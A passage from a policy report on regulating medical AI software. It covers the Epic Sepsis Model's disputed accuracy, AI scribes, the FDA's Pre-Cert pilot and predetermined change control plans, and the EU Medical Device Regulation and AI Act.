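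Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and often gave false alarms, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

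Epic disputed the study, and the two sides were partly measuring different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so some of its apparent accuracy came from cases where a doctor already suspected an infection.

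*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites other outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A 2026 review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget, so Michigan's result was typical.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

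| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with the alarm set to catch 60 percent of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Organizations using it in August 2025, according to Epic | more than 100 | 95 |

The second version did better at every site, but roughly three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. The study's design also somewhat favors it, because Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

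*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the new version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before the decision on whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 on the definition the model was trained for, but 0.75 when counting only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when someone suspects sepsis. Wong and colleagues found only small drops in a similar check, so the amount of warning the model adds may vary by hospital.

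This history weakens the case for relying on the market to correct a bad product. Independent researchers found the problem and Epic built something better, but this took four years, and nearly three years after the new version came out, more organizations were using the old one than the new one. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

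It is less clear that FDA review would have done better. Judging by the holds on detection software, the FDA would probably have questioned the model's use of billing codes and antibiotic orders. But it has cleared many AI devices whose makers stated that they had done no clinical performance study. The studies of the model also don't measure whether patients died or recovered because of it, so they can't be used to estimate the harm.

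The sepsis model is also an imperfect example of the Cures Act's effects. The FDA lists software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, because a doctor facing an emergency has no time to review its reasoning. Epic's model spread while the agency was still drafting its interpretation of the act, and hospitals kept using it after the 2022 version came out. The case shows what happens when companies don't go through a required review, rather than when Congress removes the requirement. It also suggests that established companies gain when this happens. Epic could give doctors the model through records software that hospitals already had, while a start-up with a better sepsis test would have had to persuade each hospital from scratch, without an FDA decision to point to.

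### AI note-taking tools

AI note-taking tools, often called AI scribes, fit the Act's exclusions better. They record a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note for the medical record. A tool that does only this is doing clerical work and needs no FDA clearance.

AI scribes have spread quickly. The Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' group in California, reported in 2025 that its doctors had used them in more than 2.5 million visits in a little over a year. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that 8,272 privately insured patients received an AI service with its own billing code over six years.

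The absence of review explains only part of this gap. A scribe is useful in almost any visit, while a retinal test suits only people with diabetes. A scribe also saves the doctor's time, so a hospital has a reason to pay for it directly without waiting for a billing code. Unreviewed software can reach patients on a scale that no reviewed AI service with its own billing code has matched, but this does not show that reviewed products would have spread as fast without FDA review.

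Scribes can still affect care. If a draft leaves out a symptom and the doctor signs it, the next doctor will rely on an incomplete record, and the scribe's maker, unlike a device maker, has no duty to report the error. The tools can also move toward diagnosis. Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA will not enforce its rules against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as the radiologist reviews and finalizes the draft. If the same software also reads the image, it needs clearance. A company can therefore add a good deal of medical judgment to a documentation tool before it needs FDA review.

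### Whether the Act increased innovation

There appears to be no controlled study of how the Cures Act affected entry or investment in medical software, and one would be hard to design. Researchers lose their product count when the rule changes, as they do for devices moved to Class I. The date of the change is also unclear, because the exclusion became law in 2016 but companies did not learn the FDA's final interpretation until 2022. The law may also have changed little for some low-risk software, which the FDA had already chosen not to regulate.

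Venture capital records might allow a rough test. Researchers could compare funding before and after 2016 for decision support companies and for medical imaging companies, whose products stayed under review. But image recognition was improving quickly in those years, which would have drawn money to the imaging companies anyway and hidden any benefit of the Act.

The remaining argument is about uncertainty. In 2016 a coalition of decision support developers told the FDA that, until it defined the rules better, "powerful and potentially life-saving" tools would probably not reach doctors. Shah (2017), in *The Oversimplification of Deregulation*, quotes the coalition but argues that the Act would itself slow innovation. Without the FDA, she writes, developers have little incentive to share their algorithms, and doctors who see too many poor alerts start to ignore them all. She would have preferred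 minimum safety standards, with a period of exclusive rights for developers who went through approval. Neither Shah nor the coalition had data on products.

The invented wound-tracking tool from the first section shows how an unclear boundary could deter a company. Without review, the tool earns $8 million more than its $12 million development cost. Suppose the company launches it as a non-device and the FDA orders it off the market before it earns anything, so that the company loses the $12 million. If *q* is the chance of that happening, the launch makes sense only if

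$$8(1-q) > 12q$$

which means that *q* must be below 40 percent. A cautious founder with one product would want a much lower figure, while a large company could absorb the loss.

A company can reduce the uncertainty by asking the FDA, but asking has sometimes been risky. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies on FDA rules, say the agency would tell smaller firms that asked that their products were devices, even when those products were much like the heart rate monitors that Apple, Garmin and Google sold without review. This is anecdotal evidence from two lawyers, but it fits Stern's finding that unsettled requirements delay companies even when the technology is familiar. It also suggests that the vague boundary protected large companies, which could bear the risk of going ahead without asking.

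If that is right, the 2026 wellness policy should bring in more small makers of wearable sensors than the decision support guidance brings in small software firms, because the FDA drew a clearer line for wellness products. Company registrations and funding over the next few years could test this, though imperfectly, because investors know the FDA can withdraw either policy without going back to Congress.

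## Rules for software that keeps changing: company certification and change control plans

The FDA clears one version of a product, but software makers expect to keep changing it. The maker of a 510(k) device must file again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or any major change in the intended use. For smaller changes, it only has to record its reasoning in its own files, which the industry calls a letter to file. Retraining a model on data from more patients, or adapting it to another company's scanner, may well require a new filing.

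Leaving a model unchanged is also risky, because it can become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their mix of patients shifts. Engineers call this drift. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that the FDA's adverse event database misses this gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. They also note that makers generally lock their AI models after authorization. If makers do this to avoid new submissions, review is slowing improvements to products that have already passed it. The FDA has tried certifying companies and approving changes in advance, and anyone licensing frontier models would have to consider the same options.

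### Certifying the company

In July 2017 the FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot for standalone medical software. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the agency planned to assess a company's quality and organization, then decide whether a given product needed premarket review and, if so, shorten that review. The FDA would then check how the product performed in use.

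Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung, Johnson & Johnson, Roche and Pear Therapeutics, which made prescription apps and later went bankrupt. The limit of nine came from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before they ask ten or more people or firms the same questions.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes the appraisals. FDA staff met the companies' software engineers, security specialists, clinical staff and customer service teams. They identified 250 performance measures and sorted the common ones into nine groups, such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing a faulty release and returning to the previous one). Staff learned more from these figures than from written procedures alone. But the FDA had not set criteria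 before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support a decision about a product.

The agency then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal submission. Reviewers reviewed old submissions again, with a summary of the company's appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents. They concluded that they needed either a bare statement that the company was certified or a full report on its appraisal, because anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

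For new products, the FDA planned to compare real De Novo reviews with mock files prepared the Pre-Cert way, but the device law limited what it could do. It could not demand information that the law did not already require, so it depended on what the companies volunteered, and each company's information took a different form. It also had to restrict the formal pilot to De Novo requests, and few of the nine companies had a suitable product. The special controls that the FDA writes for a new De Novo device apply to every later device of that type, so controls written for a certified company would have covered competitors that nobody had appraised.

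In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and said it would need new legislation to run such a program. Three senators had questioned the program's legal basis in 2018, according to Enzyme's *FDA Pilot SaMD Precertification Program Offers Few Insights* (2022). In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new authority over AI, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported.

A new law would not have removed every obstacle. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace checks on each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It had not worked out which low-risk devices could rely on an appraisal alone. The agency used similar reasoning when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition in 2026. A company's defect log may show that it fixes bugs quickly, but it provides little evidence of whether a new algorithm finds tumors.

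Pre-Cert produced no evidence about innovation either, because every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review. Certification might have helped established firms most, because start-ups have few complaints or releases to measure.

### Approving changes in advance

While the pilot was still running, the FDA proposed a narrower approach in an April 2019 discussion paper. A maker could describe its future changes when it first filed, so that the agency could authorize the product and the changes together. The FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). It began accepting such plans before it had explicit authority, as Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

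Congress supplied the legal authority for change control plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device law. A maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that follows its authorized plan. The FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C applies to all devices, not only to AI, according to *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* by Paulsen (2024), an FDA digital health official. In August 2024 the FDA published draft guidance on plans for devices in general. These plans could cover changes to sterilization, packaging or raw materials, according to Citeline's *FDA Drops Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*.

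The FDA issued draft guidance on change control plans for AI in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the final version stuck closely to the draft, apart from widening its scope from machine learning to AI in general. RAPS (2024) noted a new section on version control. The FDA reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025), and still asks for the same three parts.

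A plan begins with a *description of modifications*. The maker lists each change it intends to make, how often it expects to make it, whether a person or the software itself will carry it out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA names several types of change that may qualify:

- retraining on new data of the same kind to make the device more accurate
- new inputs, such as scans from another brand of scanner or the patient's age
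- limited changes in use, such as adapting the device to a subgroup within the population the FDA has already authorized

Companies have struggled to choose the right level of detail for their change control plans. *FDA official discusses use cases, limits for device PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that Paulsen advised them at a conference to propose a "handful" of focused changes instead of listing everything they might do.

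The *modification protocol* covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it. The maker has to set the pass marks in advance and keep the test data separate from the training data. It must also produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keep it on file, so a plan removes the wait for a decision but not the work of testing.

In the *impact assessment*, the maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, including bias against some groups of patients, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

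### What a plan cannot cover

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The FDA also expects the device to stay within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients named on the label, but it makes exceptions for some small changes, such as using the device with an additional component. A company with clearance for software that detects lung nodules cannot use a plan to make it start detecting broken ribs.

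If the company departs from its plan, for instance by releasing an update that missed its pass mark, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize it or get a court order. Changing the plan normally requires another submission.

When a product has a change control plan, the law allows only the version that the FDA reviewed to serve as a predicate for new devices, not a later version that the maker updated under the plan. Otherwise, competitors could base their own clearances on changes that no reviewer had seen.

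None of this allows a model to adjust itself after each patient without anyone checking the result. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but it asks companies to set limits on how far the software may change. Paulsen's list of considerations adds monitoring at several sites and a way to tell users when the software has changed.

An experiment by Afdideh and colleagues shows why the checks matter. They retrained a sepsis model ten times on growing sets of patient records and corrupted the final batch with false labels and distorted measurements. The share of sepsis cases that the model caught fell from 72 percent at the start to 43 percent, but its AUC, the usual summary of accuracy, fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. A model allowed to update without checks would have stayed in use in that state, and so would one whose plan set a pass mark only for AUC. Real data are rarely this bad,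 but the result shows that a plan can miss a serious decline if its protocol uses the wrong measures.

### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA's Fibresolve is one of the few products with a published account of an update made under a change control plan. It analyzes chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish this disease from more than 200 others that affect the same tissue, and sometimes resort to a surgical biopsy, which carries risks.

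IMVARIA filed a De Novo request on June 29, 2022, and the FDA granted it on January 12, 2024, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) DEN220040*. That took 562 days, compared with a median of 372 for the AI-enabled De Novos of 2024. Reviewing the change control plan may have added to the time, but one case is not enough to tell.

The original version used only the CT scan. IMVARIA then added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and combined the results of the two models. When the extra information is missing, the software uses the original version.

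The plan had set the tests in advance. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original, sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. The company also had to show, allowing for statistical uncertainty, that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, of whom 83 had the disease.

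| Patients tested | Measure | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Among all 300 patients, the new version found three more people with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases among patients whose lung function was still good, so the added information did not help with the hardest diagnoses.

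The comparison required only that the update not be much worse than the original, so a slightly worse version could also have passed it. Sensitivity rose by an estimated 3.6 points, with a range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 9.1. If the results had been reversed, with the new version finding three fewer patients, the worst plausible loss would have been 9.1 points, still inside the 10-point limit. That version might have failed the separate requirement to be clearly above 30 percent. A limit like this is safest when the company always compares updates with the version that the FDA reviewed, as IMVARIA did here. If it compared each update only with the one before, a product could lose a few points every time and never fail the comparison.

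Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison fair, but the scans date from 2005 to 2018. FDA had already warned in its *De Novo Summary (DEN220040)* that the results might not apply to newer equipment, and partly for that reason it required the company to collect data after launch. If IMVARIA keeps reusing the same 300 patients for later updates, it will also become more likely to pick a version that suits those patients by luck.

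### Four updates a year

How much time a plan saves depends on what the maker would have filed without one, which may be a Traditional or a Special 510(k). The FDA accepts a Special when well-established methods exist for testing the change and reviewers can judge the results from a summary. The table below uses Innolitics' median review times for the second quarter of 2026.

Suppose a company finishes an update every three months and files each one as soon as it is ready.

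| Route | Wait per update | Total for four updates | What users have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional 510(k) | 170.5 days | 682 days | A version one or two updates behind |
| Special 510(k) | 29 days | 116 days | The newest version about two-thirds of the time |
| PCCP | none | none | The newest version |

The totals add together waits that overlap. A company that waited for each Traditional clearance before filing the next could release only two updates a year. The table also leaves out the company's own testing, which it has to do whichever route it takes.

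A plan takes time to prepare and negotiate, which can delay the original launch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plan delays the launch by 30 days and that each update adds 5 percent to the product's value. Compared with Traditional 510(k)s, the plan saves 682 days of waiting a year. Each of those days is worth only 5 percent of a day's full sales, so the saving is equivalent to about 34 days of sales, and the company makes up the lost month within a year. Compared with Specials, the saving is equivalent to about 6 days of sales a year, and making up the lost month would take more than five years.

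A change control plan is worth most to a company whose updates are frequent, valuable and too complicated for a Special 510(k). It loses most of its value if updates are small or come once a year.

The FDA generally expects a company to submit a Traditional or Abbreviated 510(k) to add a change control plan to a product already on the market, although a Special 510(k) may be enough to revise an existing plan. The company can keep selling its current version in the meantime, but it has to go through one full review to avoid later ones.

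### How many makers use plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest count in a research letter, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. They identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had an authorized plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

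Almarie and colleagues found far more. They read the FDA's public summaries for 168 devices authorized in 2024 and found that 28 of them (16.7 percent) had a change control plan.

Part of the gap comes from the number of devices in each study. Later counts for 2024 range from 235 to 253 devices, so if Almarie and colleagues found every plan, the true share for that year would be 11 or 12 percent. Both counts of plans could then be correct only if 28 of the 43 plans dated from 2024. At least one came in 2023, so at most 14 would be left for 2025. The FDA authorized 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, so the share with a plan would have fallen to about 4 percent in the year after the agency finalized its guidance, which is possible but unlikely.

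A difference in method is a better explanation. Dabek and colleagues used FDA databases to count authorized plans. Almarie and colleagues counted plans mentioned in summaries, which might include plans that the FDA did not authorize for that device. Nobody has compared the two lists device by device. Dabek and colleagues' figure for authorized plans is probably more accurate, since their total of 794 nearly matches Lee and Youn's 792 for the same years. On either count, more than four out of five devices had no plan.

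Almarie and colleagues also found that 24 percent of devices from American companies had a change control plan, compared with 11 percent of devices from foreign ones. The share was 12 percent in radiology and 30 percent in all other fields combined. The numbers are small, but foreign companies may gain less from a plan if regulators in their other markets would still want to review each update.

The public learns only part of what the plans contain. Dabek and colleagues found that 90 percent of the public documents for devices with a plan listed the planned changes, 83 percent described the protocol and 72 percent mentioned an impact assessment. Of the companies that said how they would tell users about an update, 70 percent would change the labeling or instructions, and 33 percent would show a message in the software. A doctor who does not reread the instructions might miss a change in how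 the program behaves.

### Why so few

The Special 510(k) probably explains part of the low use of change control plans, because it removes most of the delay that a plan is supposed to remove and does not require the company to predict its changes years ahead. But it cannot be the full explanation, because companies do not use it much either. Almarie and colleagues counted 20 Specials among the 510(k) clearances of 2024, about three for every hundred AI-enabled devices the FDA had already authorized. Some Traditional filings were also updates, so the total number of reviewed updates was higher.

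That low figure suggests that many makers rarely change their models in ways that need review. Retraining takes new scans and experts to label them, and hospitals may not want software that behaves differently every few months. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues' account of Fibresolve, published about 30 months after its authorization, covers one update. Companies may also change models rarely because review is a nuisance. If so, the rule is itself reducing the number of changes, and the low figure doesn't show that the rule is harmless. The FDA's records cannot separate these explanations.

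Many changes may need no submission. Paulsen said that some companies had proposed plans for changes that needed only a letter to file, and she advised companies to focus on changes that would otherwise need a submission. Nobody outside the companies knows how many letters to file they write, but if most updates need only a letter, firms lose little by having no plan.

The effort of preparing a plan is the explanation with the most direct testimony. Cassie Scherer, who ran digital health policy at the device maker Medtronic, told the same conference that a company has to do much of its usual post-launch work before launch and know what the next generations of its product will look like. She advised companies to keep the plan separate from the rest of the filing, so that they could drop it at the last minute if the FDA's questions about it threatened the clearance. Under the FDA's guidance,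 the agency may authorize a device once the maker withdraws a plan with unresolved problems. The count of 43 does not include those withdrawn plans, and it would be useful for the FDA to publish their number.

Finally, change control plans were new. Well over half of the devices in Dabek and colleagues' sample were authorized before 2025, so their makers filed before the FDA had finalized its guidance. Some makers may have waited for the agency's expectations to settle, as Stern's work on high-risk devices would predict, and use could rise as those expectations become familiar. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, so the process does not seem open only to large firms. They concluded that barriers remain "unidentified."

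The FDA offered companies change control plans as a way to avoid review of updates, and most did not use them. This is mild evidence against the claim that such review greatly slows medical AI. The evidence would be stronger if plans were cheap, but Scherer's account suggests that they are not. A better test would compare companies that have plans with similar companies that don't, looking at how often they update their products and how much the updates improve them. Some of the necessary data exist, because the FDA recommends that makers describe each change in their labeling.

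### Change plans outside the United States

A change control plan would be more useful if several regulators accepted it. On August 6, 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities that tries to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It covers only software, whereas section 515C covers every device. Its plans have the same three parts as the FDA's, under slightly different names. According to Al-Faruque, the forum wants regulators to keep changes within the original intended use, match their scrutiny to the risk, ask for evidence throughout the product's life and be open with users.

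The forum also said that plans make the first submission more complicated for both the company and the regulator, and that differences between countries may complicate a global launch. The document is not binding, so each authority has to adopt it through its own rules. Australia's regulator, the TGA, has drafted its own guidance.

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems in general, takes a similar approach. Its high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need a notified body's certificate. Under Article 43(4), the provider of a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification." For systems that continue to learn after launch, a change does not count as substantial if the provider defined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

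The exception resembles an FDA plan, but Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the law does not specify how precisely a provider must define the changes. The FDA's guidance explains what to write about data, retraining, testing and release, and the agency expects to work with the company on any revisions the plan needs during review. A European company would have to guess how much detail its notified body will accept.

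A device covered by the AI Act must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The MDR has no equivalent of "substantial modification," and notified bodies handle changes under their own procedures, so a change that the AI Act exempts may still need a notified body's attention under device law. Afdideh and colleagues conclude that no EU instrument yet provides a route equivalent to an FDA change control plan. A 2026 amendment lets the European Commission limit some AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. This may reduce duplication, but it does not create such a route.

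Until the EU settles the standards, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it changes the clinical performance recorded in the documentation. On that cautious reading, an update like Fibresolve's, which was meant to improve the recorded accuracy, could need a new assessment in Europe unless the company had defined it in enough detail beforehand. In the United States, the company could release the update once it had finished its own tests.

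## The EU Medical Device Regulation and software

Since 2016, Congress and the FDA have mostly loosened the rules for medical software, while the European Union has tightened its own. The EU is therefore the obvious place to look for products that stricter review delayed or drove away. Its Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced directives from the 1990s and has applied since May 26, 2021.

The reform grew out of scandals over implants. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) describes how the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had for years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material its notified body had approved. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also had safety problems. None of these products was software, but according to Svempe's literature review, the old 1993 directive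 was also a poor fit for modern software.

### Rule 11 and one app

The old directive had no classification rule written for software. Most standalone software fell into Class I by default, so its maker could certify it without any outside check. The MDR's Rule 11 sorts software by what could go wrong if its information misleads someone:

- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa.
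- It moves up to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or an operation, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in Class I.

Almost any program with a medical purpose informs a decision about diagnosis or treatment, so little software stays in Class I.

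A hypothetical phone app photographs a mole and tells the user either that the mole looks harmless or that a doctor should see it.

| | Old directive | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Probably I | IIa or IIb, arguably III |
| Who checks it before sale | The maker | A notified body, which audits the maker's quality system and reviews its technical file |
| Clinical evidence | The maker's own evaluation | An evaluation that the notified body reviews |
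| Certificate | None | Valid for at most five years |

The app's new class is uncertain. A missed melanoma can kill, so a literal reading of the rule puts the app in Class III. EU guidance allows a lower class, depending on how much weight the software's output carries. For a life-threatening disease, software that makes the diagnosis is in Class III, software that guides the next step is in IIb, and software that only adds information is in IIa. The maker can therefore influence the class by how it describes the app, much as an American developer can influence the status of decision support software by what it discloses.

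The maker can also drop the medical claim. If the app only stores photographs so that users can compare them, it may not be a medical device. Svempe's review cites a case involving the company Brain Products, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a product needs no medical CE mark if its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose.

### Clinical evidence and a moving deadline

Under the MDR, a maker can still rely on studies of a similar device instead of running its own, but it must prove the two devices are equivalent, and for software this includes comparing the algorithms. According to Svempe's review, EU guidance says this comparison should cover function and clinical performance, not the code. Competitors still keep their algorithms secret, and an outsider can learn only a limited amount about a machine-learning model from its results. For Class III devices, the maker needs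 a contract giving it continuing access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors would sign one.

An American company filing a 510(k) can usually base its comparison on the FDA's public summary of a rival's product. A European start-up is more likely to need its own data. An established company can more easily claim equivalence to an earlier version of its own product, because it has that version's files.

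The EU postponed the MDR's start from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic, then repeatedly extended the period in which products approved under the old rules could stay on sale. That period now ends in December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. Products that Rule 11 moved out of Class I also have until the end of 2028. Their makers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September, and they may not significantly change the product's design or purpose in the meantime.

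Under EU guidance on that last condition, fixing a software bug is usually acceptable, but a new algorithm generally counts as a significant change. The maker of an old mole app can keep selling it until 2028 without a notified body's certificate, provided the app does not change significantly. A start-up with a better app needs a certificate before its first sale. The extensions reduced the risk that existing products would disappear, but gave their makers an advantage of more than seven years over newcomers.

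The extensions also make the MDR's effect harder to measure. Many products on sale after May 2021 had not yet been through the new review, so simply comparing the market before and after that date understates any effect of the full rules.

### The queue at the notified bodies

The best figures come from the notified bodies, whose certificates manufacturers need. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission funded, includes data from all 53 bodies up to the end of February 2026. The table gives running totals since each body's designation.

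| Date | MDR applications | MDR certificates |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 |
| October 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The difference of almost 15,000 between applications and certificates does not measure how many products are waiting for certification. About 9,700 of the applications were for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers had withdrawn some applications, and one application can lead to several certificates. A single certificate can also cover many devices. The totals are also rough. The cumulative number of applications appears to fall after October 2025 because a few notified bodies changed how they counted.

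Applications rose by more than 5,500 between February and June 2024, the largest jump in the series, as manufacturers hurried to meet the May deadline for keeping old products on sale. Over the next year and a half, the gap between applications and certificates narrowed.

Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association, gives a second count in its *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). Its 41 members had issued 16,453 certificates by the end of 2025, up from 11,292 a year earlier. These totals include certificates under a sister regulation for laboratory tests. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) reported a 45 percent increase in the number of certificates issued, which is the growth in the running total. Yearly output fell slightly, from about 5,700 certificates in 2024 to about 5,200 in 2025.

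The Austrian institute's count, which covers only the MDR, rose slightly instead, from about 5,200 certificates in the year to February 2025 to 5,800 the following year. The two sources cover different bodies and count differently, and Team-NB itself gives a total of 17,260 on another slide. Both sources suggest that output has leveled off after years of rapid growth.

Most of this work concerned old products. The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveyed 152 device manufacturers in early 2026, and 86 of them said how many devices their MDR certificates covered. Of 49,671 devices, 3,121 (6 percent) had never carried a CE mark before, and the manufacturers classed only 16 as novel. Requiring an industry to recertify its existing products takes up reviewers and engineers who could have worked on new ones. The American rule changes that researchers have studied had no equivalent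 effect, because a new FDA rule rarely requires a whole industry to get its existing products authorized again.

### How long certification takes, and why

In February 2026, 51 percent of notified bodies reported that certifying both a manufacturer's quality system and a product usually took 13 to 18 months. Another 31 percent said 19 to 24 months, and 10 percent said longer. These times are measured from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, which they do within two months of the application in about two-thirds of cases.

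By comparison, the FDA's median time for AI-enabled 510(k) devices was 142 days in 2025. Certification in Europe therefore seems to take about three or four times as long, but the two periods cover different work. A first European certificate includes an audit of the company's whole quality system, whereas the FDA does not normally inspect a company before clearing its 510(k). A European company does not repeat the full audit for its next product.

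Each notified body counts equally in the European percentages, however many certificates it has issued. Of Team-NB's 41 members, 33 had issued fewer than 300 certificates each and two had issued more than 1,000. Manufacturers report longer waits than notified bodies do. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 54 percent of the 108 manufacturers that answered said it took more than 18 months to get both certificates, compared with 36 percent of notified bodies surveyed around the same date. Manufacturers that had a bad experience may have been more likely to take part, and notified bodies have a reason to describe their own work as prompt.

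Manufacturers cause some of the delay. In mid-2025, notified bodies attributed an average of 58 percent of the process time to the manufacturer and 42 percent to themselves, according to *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. The European Commission reports that 71 percent of notified bodies found most clinical or performance evaluation reports incomplete or inaccurate. These figures all come from the notified bodies, and a company that cannot find out what its notified body wants will also send an incomplete file. Of the 35 software makers that Svempe surveyed in 2025, 19 said they lacked regulatory guidance.

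By February 2026, notified bodies had refused 989 of 31,902 applications, or about 3 percent, and seldom on safety grounds. Of the 524 refusals with a recorded reason, 30 percent were for products outside what that body may certify, 25 percent were for incomplete applications, and 16 percent were because the manufacturer had misjudged the product's class or whether it was a device at all. These shares vary a lot between surveys, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The European Commission, for example, put refusals for products outside a body's remit at 55 percent.

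### From too few certifiers to too little work

In the MDR's first years, there were too few notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices. Each needed a new designation before it could certify anything under the MDR, and the median time to get one was 1,022 days. The European Commission counted 51 designated bodies by October 2025, and stakeholders no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices.

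Newer data suggest that the shortage has reversed. At the end of 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of 52 notified bodies were accepting new clients. The same number said that manufacturers were asking to submit their files later than planned, and 20 said this affected more than half of files. Team-NB's members cut their device assessment staff by 8 percent and their subcontractors by 21 percent in 2025, the first fall in over ten years. RAPS attributes the cuts to a lower workload.

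The extended deadlines probably explain much of this. A manufacturer with an old product has until 2027 or 2028 and little reason to hurry, particularly if it expects the EU to relax the rules first. At 22 of the 52 notified bodies, fewer than a quarter of the clients with old certificates had finished moving their products to the new rules. A second rush before the final deadlines therefore seems likely, and the notified bodies now have fewer staff to handle it.

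A start-up with a new app may benefit from the lull. It still faces the cost and the wait, but is less likely to be refused a contract than in 2022.

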